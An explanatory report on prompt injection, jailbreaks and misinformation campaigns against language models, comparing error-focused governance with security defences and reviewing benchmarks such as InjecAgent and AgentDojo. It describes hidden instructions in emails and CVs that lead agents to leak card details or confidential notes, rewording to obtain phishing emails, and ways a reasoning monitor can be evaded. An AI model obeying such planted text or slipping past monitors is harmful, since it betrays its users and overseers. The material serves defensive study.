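# Security defences for language models against prompt injection, jailbreaks and misinformation campaigns

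## What are the three threats, and what does governing for error mean?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large quantity of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Companies build chatbots, search tools and office assistants on such models. The models make mistakes, and much of the guidance on using them aims to catch them. People also cause failures deliberately. An attacker may slip instructions into the text a model reads (prompt injection), a user may get a model to break its own safety rules (a jailbreak), and an organised group may use or mislead models to spread false claims (a misinformation campaign). Security defences are measures against such opponents.

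### How text reaches a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the standard formal description, which Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, set out, the model gives a probability to a whole sequence of tokens by multiplying the probability of each token given all the tokens before it:

P(y) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_T−1)

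To produce a reply, the software chooses a next token according to the probabilities the model predicts from the sequence so far, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

In a finished product, the sequence is already long before the reply begins. It usually opens with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request. Many products also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents when the user asks a question and adds their text to what the model reads. The user typically sees only part of the sequence. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, notes that the hidden part can include descriptions of the tools the model may use and policy text from company files.

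All of this reaches the model as one sequence, and the formula above has no term for who wrote each part. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, because "there is only ever 'next token'". By contrast, a programmer can pass a customer's entry to a database in a form that the database engine will never run as a command. Developers of language models use marker tokens to label the system prompt and the user's turn, and they train models to give those labels weight. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence, so a model's tendency to follow them is learned and not guaranteed.

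An agent is a language model that can take actions through tools such as email, a browser or a file system. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the sequence, from which the model continues. Tools therefore give outside text another way to reach the model, and they let the model's output affect things outside the conversation. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. In an OWASP announcement (OWASP, 2026), Steve Wilson describes a shift from models that generate content to agents that act on their own. According to OWASP's 2026 list, as quoted by Invicti, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" once a model's output drives a tool call.

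### Mistakes that nobody intended

A hallucination is an unintended output that is fluent but false or unsupported. According to OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, hallucinations occur when a model fills gaps in its training data with statistical patterns. Air Canada lost a lawsuit after its chatbot misinformed travellers, and ChatGPT has given lawyers nonexistent court cases. Chen and colleagues cite the technology news site CNET, which published personal finance articles written by a generative AI system; an internal review later found factual errors in more than half of them.

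Error-focused governance is the set of rules and practices for finding and correcting such unintended mistakes. OWASP's entry lists typical remedies. Developers should connect the model to verified sources, validate important outputs automatically, label AI-generated text and tell users about the model's limits. Organisations should have people check sensitive answers, and should train those people, because readers tend to trust fluent text more than it deserves, a tendency OWASP calls overreliance.

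Some of these measures are reasoning-level safeguards, which improve or expose how a model or its user reaches a conclusion. One example is an uncertainty cue. The product might show that the model has only 60% confidence in an answer, which helps the reader decide what to check. The cue is useful to the extent that the model is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. Another example is a reasoning record, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer so that a reviewer can look for the step that went wrong.

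A security defence is instead built on the assumption that someone is trying to defeat it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's list advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. One common component is a classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or forbidden. A layered defence combines several measures so that one may stop what another misses.

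The same activity can be either error-focused governance or a security defence. A person who checks an assistant's drafts for wrong dates is governing for error. The review becomes a security defence if that person also knows that a draft may be the work of an intruder, can check where its instructions came from, and has the authority to block it.

Researchers often divide their subject along similar lines. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a survey that covers models used as their developers intended, and leaves disinformation, cyberattacks and other deliberate misuse to separate bodies of work. The division is not strict, since the survey has a full chapter on attacks and defences alongside its chapters on hallucination and uncertainty.

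### Who acts, and against whom

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the product. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, mentions a customer who tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a car for one dollar. The sale went against what the dealership had set the chatbot up to do, though it broke no rule about dangerous content. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material that the model will read, and so needs no access to the product. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists web pages, documents, emails and support tickets as places where the text may appear.

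A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety rules forbid, such as working malware. The user is the adversary, and the harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation.

A misinformation campaign is an organised, deliberate effort to spread false claims. Such campaigns long predate language models, but a model can now write the material, or absorb it and repeat it to people who trust its answers. Campaigners may try to cause this repetition through data poisoning, which means planting material in a model's training data, or in the documents it searches, to change its outputs.

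| | Who acts | Channel | Against whom | To what end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, for comparison | Nobody | The model's own predictions | Whoever relies on the answer | None |
| Direct prompt injection | The person typing | The chat or input field | The developer of the product | To override the developer's instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | A page, email or file that the model reads | Usually the user | To make the model serve the outsider |
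| Jailbreak | The user | The conversation | The model's maker, and those whom the output harms | To obtain forbidden output |
| Misinformation campaign | An organised group | Public text that a model writes, learns from or retrieves | The public, or a part of it | To spread a false claim |

NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the United States standards agency, also sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, and adds what the attacker can do and knows. These additions matter for testing because an adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to suit it. A defence that stops a fixed list of old attacks may still fail against an adaptive attacker.

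### One email assistant, four failures

Suppose an office worker gives an assistant access to her mailbox and asks each morning for a summary of her unread messages.

A supplier writes that a delivery has moved from the 14th to the 21st, but the assistant's summary gives the 14th. Nobody intended the error, and anyone who opens the supplier's email will see the correct date.

On Tuesday an attacker sends the worker a message, a case Li and Fung (2025) walk through in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*. The message looks like a routine project update, but a line near the end is an instruction to search her old mail for credit card details and send them to an outside address. When she asks for her usual summary, the software collects her unread messages, including the attacker's, and joins their text to the developer's instruction to summarise. The model now has two instructions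 in its sequence, and it may follow the attacker's instead of the developer's, or both. The result depends on the assistant's tools. If it can only write summaries, it might produce a strange or misleading one. If it can search the mailbox and send mail, it could send out the card details without her seeing anything unusual.

On Wednesday the worker herself is the adversary. She asks the assistant for an email that imitates a bank and collects passwords. It refuses, and she rewords the request until it complies, which is a jailbreak. The victims are the people who will receive the email. A jailbreak is only necessary when a model refuses, and models have not always refused such requests. Li and Fung cite work by Saha Roy and colleagues in which GPT-4 and other models of the time produced functional phishing emails, often without any complex jailbreak.

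On Thursday, two newsletters in her inbox report that a regulator is about to close a certain bank. The report is false, and a group that wants customers to panic has spread it widely enough for both newsletters to pick it up. The assistant summarises them faithfully. Neither newsletter contains an instruction to the assistant, and no safety rule is at stake. Comparing the assistant's summary with the emails exposed Monday's error, but a reviewer who did the same here would find nothing wrong.

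### Is a jailbreak a kind of prompt injection?

Writers disagree on where prompt injection ends and jailbreaking begins. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* says that people often use the terms as synonyms, but treats them as different techniques. Willison (2024), a software developer, complains on his weblog about people who write "prompt injection" when they mean "jailbreaking".

Simon Willison's definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, depend on how the developer built the product. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins the developer's trusted prompt to someone else's untrusted text. If the application doesn't join the two, the attack isn't prompt injection. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack on websites that paste a visitor's entry into a database command. Jailbreaking, in his usage, attacks the model's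 own safety filters. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) says he regarded jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until an exchange on X persuaded him that the two are distinct problems.

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker gets the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. SC Media reports that OWASP's 2023 description tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks, while the 2025 text distinguishes more clearly between direct and indirect injection.

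Li and Fung argue that prompt injection is a technique and jailbreaking is an objective, so listing them side by side is a mistake, like including both lock-picking and theft in a list of crimes. On their account, an attacker uses prompt injection to jailbreak a model or to make it reveal its system prompt.

The disagreement is clearest when someone prompts a model directly, with no developer's prompt in place, and gets it to give forbidden instructions. For Willison, this is a jailbreak and cannot be an injection. OWASP would count it as both, and Li and Fung would call it an injection with a jailbreak as its goal. Li and Fung's objection is logically sound, but it weakens Willison's scheme less than it weakens the lists they criticise, because he consistently sorts attacks by whether they target the application or the model.

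It is also practical to keep the two terms separate because OWASP prescribes different remedies for jailbreaks, even though it classifies them as a form of prompt injection. Application developers can reduce injection through system prompts and input handling, but effective prevention of jailbreaks requires the model's developer to keep updating its training and safety mechanisms.

OWASP's definition of prompt injection is also broad enough to include accidents, in which a user innocently types something that makes the model behave in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine describes the 2026 edition in similar terms, with input from "a legitimate user" or a malicious actor. The narrower definition requires an attacker, so it groups accidents with the other errors.

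### Misinformation without a campaign

"Misinformation" causes more confusion than "injection". Propaganda researchers usually distinguish misinformation, which is false whether or not anyone means to deceive, from disinformation, which someone spreads in order to deceive. A book chapter published by Manning adds malinformation, which is true but spread to cause harm, and separates the three by factual accuracy and intent to harm. Since a misinformation campaign is deliberate by definition, many authors call it a disinformation campaign or an influence operation.

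Security lists often use "misinformation" differently. In OWASP's lists, it means credible but false or misleading output from a model, and hallucination is a main cause. Indusface, a security vendor, warns readers not to equate the OWASP entry with disinformation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that misinformation rose from ninth to seventh place in the 2026 list, but this ranking is about unreliable models rather than propaganda.

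Even so, an attacker can exploit an error that nobody induced. OWASP's 2025 entry describes attackers who study which hallucinated software packages coding assistants tend to recommend, and then publish malicious packages under those names.

### Measuring attacks

Tests of defences mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate describes a single attempt, but attackers can often try again. At a rate of 2%, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a defence that blocks or misses one copy of an attack may well do the same with the next.

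The rate also depends as much on the attack as on the model. Li and Fung report that researchers refined an existing attack and raised its success rate against Llama-3, a model from Meta, from 14% to 80%. A low rate therefore means little unless one knows who was attacking and how hard they tried. The rate also depends on what the testers count as the attacker's goal. If an email assistant begins to follow a planted instruction but never sends the data, some testers may count the attack as a success and others as a failure. Misinformation campaigns fit the measure least well, because their goal is to change what people believe, and a test that examines only the model's output cannot detect such a change.

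## Why do safeguards against mistakes fail to cover deliberate attacks?

Four researchers with backgrounds in medicine, economics and public health set out error-focused governance in unusual detail in a planned series of five papers. The current versions date from April 2026 and build on a 2025 paper. Part I, *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), is the overview. Parts II to IV deal with the people who use language models. Part V, which the authors say is still in development, deals with the models themselves.

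The series starts from the problem that a language model writes in the same fluent, confident prose whether it is recalling a fact, inferring a conclusion or guessing. People are prone to a similar confusion, since their own conclusions often feel like facts. When a reader trusts the model's answer, neither the reader nor the model is likely to detect that it has no support.

### Three traps for the reader

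*Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Part II; Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes three traps. A reader may mistake the map for the territory by treating a description as the thing it describes, or mistake intuition for reasoning by accepting an answer because it feels right. A reader may also take agreement for proof when the model has only repeated what the reader already assumed.

They illustrate the traps with a small test in which they asked ChatGPT where to find the Atlas Sheep, an endangered species that does not exist. The model replied that the animal lives in the Atlas Mountains of Morocco and Algeria, and that conservation had stabilised its population at around 10,000. The answer presents an invention as fact, includes detail that makes it feel true, and confirms the questioner's assumption.

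The paper concludes that technical fixes can solve only part of the problem. Retrieval, filters and better training data may reduce a model's errors, but they do not determine how readers interpret its output. The paper draws a comparison with cars, which became safe through driver training as well as seatbelts and airbags.

### Two layers for reasoning and one for control

*Governing Reflective Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), Part III, describes a scheme whose Layer 1 is for the human user. The user frames the problem, the model writes, and the user tests what it wrote, in a loop. The interface adds uncertainty cues and logs each revision.

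Part IV, *From Consumption to Reflection* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), turns the loop into a workflow. Software watches the conversation for warning signs, such as a fluent answer with little evidence or a quick conclusion with no alternatives. It then interrupts with a prompt. The full version has five steps:

1. The user considers whether stress or time pressure is affecting the judgement.
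2. The user states what evidence would prove the interpretation wrong.
3. The user waits, perhaps for 15 minutes, and looks again.
4. The user considers whether the reasoning would survive a colleague's review.
5. The user records the expected outcome and later compares it with what happened.

Casual users would see only a light cue, while doctors and lawyers would go through the whole cycle. For high-stakes decisions, the software also produces an Auditable Reasoning Trace, a timestamped record that links the user's framing, the model's output, the reflection steps and the final judgement.

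Layer 2 is a proposed Epistemic Control Loop, which would monitor the model while it generates text. Rosenbacke and colleagues give it four parts. An *epistemic state* is a rough classification of what the model is doing, such as recalling something familiar or extrapolating. An *instability signal* combines signs of trouble, such as different answers to the same question. *Regulated actuation* responds to that signal, and might make the model's word choice less random, trigger a check or use more computing power. *Epistemic memory* stores earlier conclusions that the model reached without signs of trouble, so that the software can detect an unexplained reversal.

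Layer 3, which the authors call capability governance, determines who gets access to a model, what the operator logs, what triggers escalation and how investigators handle incidents. Most security defences would belong in this layer.

Rosenbacke and colleagues connect the layers with a rule of "stabilisation before capability governance". They state explicitly that stabilisation does not precede governance in time, so regulators would not have to wait until Layers 1 and 2 work. They claim that better records of how people and models reach conclusions would let institutions intervene more precisely.

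Little of this has evidence behind it yet. In Part III, Rosenbacke and colleagues list six hypotheses, including that structured reflection makes users accept fewer plausible but false answers. They propose an experiment in which the same people alternate between an ordinary chat window and the new interface, but report no results. In Part II, they acknowledge that uncertainty cues have had mixed effects in earlier research and can backfire when badly designed. They call the control loop's signals "hypothesised regulatory affordances", meaning possible means of control that nobody has fully validated. For example, disagreement between a model's answers may come from uncertainty, but also from a trivial change of wording or a gap in the training data.

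### What the series says about adversaries

The four published papers mention deliberate misuse, mostly as something that investigators struggle to tell apart from accidents. They don't discuss prompt injection or jailbreaks.

In Part I, Rosenbacke and colleagues imagine that a model has given someone harmful medical or legal advice. Investigators have to assign responsibility, but they often cannot tell from the logs whether the user was misusing the model, was confused, or had trusted it too much because of how the interface presented the answer. The model might also have drifted when the user rephrased a question. In their conclusion, Rosenbacke and colleagues expect better reasoning traces to make it easier to distinguish misuse from misunderstanding.

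Part III mentions malicious intent once, in a similar list. The cheating discussed in its chapter on limitations comes from users who give superficial answers to the reflection prompts and organisations that stage reflection to pass an audit. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend random audits and expert review of the traces, which are sensible remedies for that kind of cheating.

Part IV comes closest to the subject. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence on adversarial manipulation, including data poisoning of open-source AI. They take this as a reason to govern the point at which people interpret a model's output. But they say their framework does not solve misinformation embedded in training data, which some data poisoning would produce.

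The series claims that cleaner signals help institutions to recognise misuse. It never claims to stop attacks, so it would be unfair to criticise it for failing to do so. The claim is plausible for accidents, where the problem is noise, but an attacker supplies some of the signals. In a jailbreak, the adversary writes the framing and answers the reflection prompts, so the trace records whatever the adversary wants a reviewer to read. In an indirect prompt injection, the hostile text is in a document that the model has read. Such documents are not among the four items that the trace links, although Part IV mentions data provenance when discussing compliance.

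Layer 1 also relies on the user wanting a correct answer. Asking what evidence would prove an interpretation wrong will not deter someone who is trying to obtain malware. The layer is more useful against misinformation, because the reader is honest and looking for contrary evidence might lead them to a better source. Against injection, it may help a person notice something odd in a draft email before it goes out, but it cannot help if an agent has already sent the email.

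### Errors are not aimed

Tests for mistakes usually measure how often a model goes wrong on the questions it is likely to receive. This is a reasonable measure unless an attacker is choosing questions to make the model fail and can discard every attempt that does not work.

An attacker can try many small changes in wording, any of which might change the model's response. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite research in which adding or removing a single space could produce an entirely different answer. This is an occasional nuisance for ordinary users, but it gives an attacker reason to reword a refused prompt and try again, because a refusal of one version is little evidence that the model will refuse the next.

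If a model mishandles 1% of inputs, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, and one success may be all the attacker needs. An honest user who asks 300 questions is just as likely to get at least one bad answer, but still gets about 297 good ones.

The same safeguard can protect an honest user more than it hinders a persistent attacker. If a reviewer catches two thirds of all failures, whatever their cause, an honest user who asks 300 questions suffers one uncaught error on average instead of three, so the review removes two thirds of the harm. The attacker's success rate per try also falls by two thirds, from 1% to a third of 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 300 tries falls only from 95% to about 63%. With 900 tries, it is back at 95%.

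Real attempts are seldom independent, so these figures can be too high or too low. Suppose half of all installations are immune to a certain kind of attack and the other half fail to stop it 2% of the time. The average failure rate is still 1%, but 300 tries against an installation picked at random succeed only about half the time, because repeated tries never succeed against an immune one. An operator can also lower the odds by closing an account after several suspicious attempts. But an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later tries may be more likely to succeed. The 95% therefore only illustrates the effect of repetition and shouldn't be read as a forecast for any real system.

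### What an agreement check can see

One common way of catching hallucinations is to ask a model the same question several times. When a model is guessing, its guesses tend to differ. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on several versions of this idea for their instability signal, including semantic entropy, which measures how far the answers diverge in meaning. The software groups answers that mean the same thing and computes

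H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers to a question about a date fall into groups of four, three, two and one, H is about 1.85 bits, and the software might warn the user. If all ten give the same date, H is zero.

Suppose a document in the model's input contains a planted instruction to give a certain false date, and the model follows it every time. The ten answers agree, so H is zero, as it would be for a fact the model knows well. The check measures whether the model is undecided, so it can't detect an injection that works every time. It may even do harm if the interface reports the result as high confidence.

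The check might still catch some attacks by accident, since an injection that works only four times in ten would produce visible disagreement between answers. But an attacker who knows about the check will look for an injection that works more reliably. The check can also miss ordinary errors, because a model that has learned something false from its training data may repeat it consistently.

The other parts of the proposed control loop have similar difficulties. Epistemic memory compares a new conclusion with earlier ones. If the model accepts the planted claim before it sees the correction, the software could flag the correction as an unexplained reversal. Regulated actuation may use more computing power when the model seems unstable, which is what some attackers want. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, tested an attack that uses misleading context to make a model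 reason at excessive length. It made one small reasoning model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, produce almost 30 times its usual number of tokens. A loop that responds to apparent instability with more reasoning could increase the computing power used even further.

### Orderly reasoning from a planted premise

A reasoning record is useful when the mistake lies in one of its steps. But an attacker might send a small company's payment assistant a notice, apparently from a regular supplier, that gives a new bank account. The assistant sees that the notice names the supplier, the invoice is due and the amount matches the order, so it concludes that the company should pay the new account. Each step follows from the one before, and a reviewer who checks only the logic will approve the payment. To catch the fraud, the reviewer has to check who sent the notice, for example by phoning the supplier on a number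 already on file, but a reviewer who expects only arithmetic errors may never do so.

Even an honest record of a model's steps may also be weak evidence of why it answered as it did. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in Part IV that a model computes its answer first and writes the steps afterwards to justify it. They say that altering the explanation changes how people see the answer but has little effect on accuracy. Wang and colleagues treat the steps as part of how the model reaches its answer, and the attacks they study do change final answers by planting false reasoning or a false result in the prompt. The two positions could be compatible, because text that someone puts into the prompt may influence a model more than the explanation it writes for itself.

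### Natural errors and attacks compared

If attacks left the same traces as ordinary mistakes, a reviewer could not tell them apart from the reasoning alone. To investigate this, Wang and colleagues collected 4,155 reasoning records, 1,044 from models working on ordinary mathematics problems and 3,111 from models under one of four attacks. Human annotators marked the faulty steps and assigned each to one of nine types of error.

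The nine types fall into three groups. Input parsing errors occur when the model misreads the problem or drops one of its conditions. Execution errors include bad logic, wrong calculations and contradictions. Process management errors concern the reasoning as a whole and occur when the model gets stuck in a loop, drifts from its goal or states a conclusion without the steps to support it.

| Source of the errors | Most common types | Share from process management |
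|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work on Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems | Logical fallacy 34.6%, calculation error 25.2% | At most 1.7% |
| Corrupted worked examples in the prompt | Goal deviation 60.8%, inconsistency 17.3% | At least 60.8% |
| A wrong answer planted before the model starts | Calculation error 48.7%, premature conclusion 33.5% | At least 33.5% |
| Misleading context that prolongs the reasoning | Misinterpretation 74.5%, goal deviation 25.0% | About 25% |
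| Crafted input that locks the model into repetition | Reasoning loop 69.6%, goal deviation 15.8% | At least 85.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that process errors do not arise from normal reasoning and strongly indicate manipulation. The contrast in their data is large, but there are reasons to be careful with it.

The natural records come from Qwen and Llama models doing mathematics, while the attacked records also cover DeepSeek and GPT models, and one of the attacks used a reading test. Some of the difference between the records may therefore come from the models or the tasks. Long tasks are a particular concern because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, an agent may build on an early guess and gradually lose its way with no attacker involved. Results on mathematics problems would show little about how often this happens.

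The planted-answer attack mostly produced what looked like calculation errors, and the misleading-context attack mostly produced misreadings. Both are ordinary mistakes, so a reviewer would probably correct them without suspecting that anyone had caused them.

Process errors that are rare in normal work can still outnumber those caused by attacks. If 100 of 100,000 flawed records, each with one error, came from the attack that causes repetition, about 85 of those 100 would show a process error. So would about 1,700 of the other 99,900, at a rate of 1.7%. Only about one process error in 21 would then come from an attack, so a process error is a good reason to stop and investigate but does not prove that an attack occurred.

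### Do errors and attacks have the same root?

Some people doubt that attacks need their own defences, because hallucination and injection both follow from how language models work. A model continues the text it receives. It has no separate mechanism for deciding whether that text is true and, as the NCSC points out, no inherent way of telling instructions from data. The Atlas Sheep case fits this view well, because a questioner put a false premise into the prompt and the model built on it. The model would have done much the same whether the premise came from an honestly mistaken user or a liar.

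Wang and colleagues provide some practical support for this view. They built a monitor, a second language model that reads each reasoning step as it appears and can halt the first model. The monitor uses the same list of nine errors for both natural failures and those caused by attacks. Its best version located the first faulty step in 87% of 450 test records and raised a false alarm on about 1% of 193 correct ones. In live attacks on 100 school-level mathematics problems, corrupted examples made DeepSeek-V3.2 give a wrong answer 78% of the time without a monitor and never with one. Attempts to plant an answer succeeded 30% of the time without a monitor and 3% with one. These figures count a halted answer as a successful defence, even though the user gets no answer.

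Tools made to catch ordinary errors varied in how well they worked against deliberate attacks. A model trained to score steps in mathematics found the first faulty step in 68% of the records. A hallucination checker found it in only 36% and flagged 84% of the correct records as faulty.

However, mistakes and vulnerability to attacks share less of a common cause than it first appears. *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) traces some hallucinations to the way developers grade models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of this theoretical work, most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, the average score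 for a guess would be p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 75%.

Better grading could therefore reduce guessing, but there is no reason to expect it to prevent much injection. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" may still follow an instruction in an email, because the instruction does not increase its uncertainty. Similarly, a perfect barrier between instructions and data would stop planted commands but would not keep the model from inventing court cases.

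Mistakes and attacks can have the same cause, but a safeguard may have to withstand different things in each case. Driver training and airbags protect people from bad luck and bad judgement, but they aren't designed to deal with someone who has cut the brake line. Those who trace both kinds of failure to a shared root are right that the same defences can help with both. Limiting what an agent may do reduces the damage from a wrong guess as well as from a hijacked instruction, and the same monitor can look for both. But a safeguard that performs well against errors may not perform well against attackers, so it needs a separate test in which someone who knows the safeguard tries to defeat it.

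Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that the monitor robustly resists adaptive evasion, but they say in their discussion of limitations that robustness against adaptive attackers needs further systematic study. Their threat model also assumes that the attacker has no direct access to the monitor. They report one case in which a model fell into a loop without producing the line breaks that the monitor uses to separate steps. The monitor received the entire loop as a single step, and the run took 50 seconds instead of the 42 it would have taken without the monitor. Such a case would barely change an average over typical records, but an attacker who learned of it could try to cause it every time.

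## How does prompt injection work, and how common is it?

Prompt injection resembles a weakness in databases that programmers learned to fix reliably decades ago. Nobody has found an equivalent fix for language models, because they process text differently.

### The boundary in a database

Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop lets customers look up their orders by surname, and a careless programmer builds each command by pasting whatever the customer types between two quotation marks. If a customer types a quotation mark followed by some SQL, the database treats that mark as the end of the surname and runs the rest as part of the command. This is called SQL injection, and it can let an attacker copy or change a whole database through the surname field.

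Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the database a command with a gap where the surname belongs, and sends the surname separately. The database parses the command before filling the gap, so nothing in the surname can change the command's structure. If a customer types SQL into the field, the database treats it as a surname and finds no matching orders.

A parameterised database query fixes the command before the input is added, so no wording of the input can change it. A language model has no equivalent step, so developers rely on labels and training, which only make it less likely to follow planted instructions. If the model ignores such instructions 99 times in 100, an attacker will look for wordings that fall in the remaining 1%.

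### Why the comparison misleads

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the shared name is dangerous because it leads security professionals who know web applications to expect a fix like the parameterised query. He thinks there is a good chance that there will never be one.

David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, an older term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers can make an attack less likely and limit the damage it does, but some risk will remain. If an organisation can't tolerate that risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

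David C advises against relying on filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" injection. Developers should assume that a successful attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and should use ordinary software to limit those tools.

He still fears that prompt injection will cause a wave of attacks like the one SQL injection caused, as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and security habits improved only after a decade of breaches.

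His pessimism is about the model and leaves open how safe a whole system can be. For example, if a program has no ability to send money, nothing the model reads can make it do so. But companies that sell these systems also expect the underlying problem to last. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

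### From planted text to the user's permissions

Willison named prompt injection in a post on 12 September 2022, when the typical attacker was a person typing into a product. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it against several applications already in use, according to a review by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*.

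David C's example is a system that scores job applicants' CVs. Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to rank 40 CVs. The agent can read the applications, search the company's files and send email from her account.

One applicant has added a sentence to their CV addressed to any AI that reads it, in type too small and pale for a person to notice. The agent's software extracts the words without their size or colour, so the model receives the hidden sentence in the same form as the rest. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the same trick on web pages, where attackers shrink text to a single pixel, make it almost transparent, or put it in comments and metadata that browsers do not display.

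If the model follows the hidden sentence instead of the recruiter's instruction, its next output may be a request to find the interviewers' notes and email them to the applicant. The software checks whether the recruiter's account is allowed to read those notes and send mail. It is, so the software does both, and the applicant gets confidential files without stealing a password. The permission check has worked correctly, because its job is to establish whose account is in use, and it has no information about who originated the request.

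The agent might then complete the ranking as usual, so the recruiter would have little reason to check her sent mail. In some products, the planted text could also leave false facts in the agent's memory and affect later conversations.

As with the email assistant, the damage depends on which tools the agent has. An agent with no tools could at worst give the applicant an inflated score. The attack is also easy to repeat. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

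### What one would have to count

The number of harmful incidents in a month can be written as

incidents = N × f × d

where N is the number of times agents read hostile text, f is the share of those readings in which the agent follows it, and d is the share of those cases in which the action does real harm. Suppose agents read hostile text 100,000 times a month and half of the successful injections do harm. If f is 0.1%, there are 50 incidents. If f is 20%, there are 10,000.

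Laboratory tests estimate f, but only for the attacks and agents the testers chose. The testers put the hostile text in front of the agent themselves, so these tests give no information about N. Scans of the web give some information about N. Evidence about d is the hardest to obtain, because someone must notice the harm, trace it to an injection and report it.

### The first benchmarks

In 2024, Zhan and colleagues published InjecAgent, an early benchmark for indirect injection. In each of its 1,054 test cases, an agent uses a tool to carry out an ordinary request, and the tool's reply contains an attacker's instruction. The agent fails if it follows that instruction. Syed and colleagues report that Zhan's team tested 30 agents, and that one built on GPT-4 failed in roughly a quarter of the cases. It failed more often when the attacker reinforced the instruction.

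InjecAgent measures whether an agent resists attacks, but not whether it finishes the user's task. An agent that stopped at every tool reply would therefore appear perfectly safe despite being useless. AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) measures both. It has 97 user tasks in simulated settings such as an office mailbox, a bank account and a travel site, and combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. When the agent finishes, a program checks what changed in the simulated setting. If the user asked the agent to pay a bill, for example, the program can check whether the agent paid it and whether any money went to the attacker.

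AgentDojo yields three scores:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- *Targeted attack success rate* is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

The scores have to be read together, because many offices would refuse to use a defence that cut the attack success rate from 25% to 2% if it also cut benign utility from 80% to 40%. AgentDojo also lets researchers add new attacks and defences, which matters because a fixed set of attacks soon becomes too easy. The early scores are now mainly of historical interest. In July 2026, Anthropic said its models had reached the top of the scale on most public injection benchmarks, so the benchmarks no longer distinguished between models.

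### Rates in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards for 2026 give injection rates by setting and number of attempts, and include some results for models from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Those comparisons use a benchmark that Gray Swan, an AI security company, built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. Gray Swan ran public competitions in which people wrote injections against leading models, then kept the attacks that worked on many of the models. The version that Anthropic reported in September 2026 had 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks are fixed, so nobody adapts them to the model being tested.

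Attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 1.0% of the time when the attacker had 15. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. In the smaller version of the benchmark that Anthropic used in July, the rate after 15 attempts was 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark.

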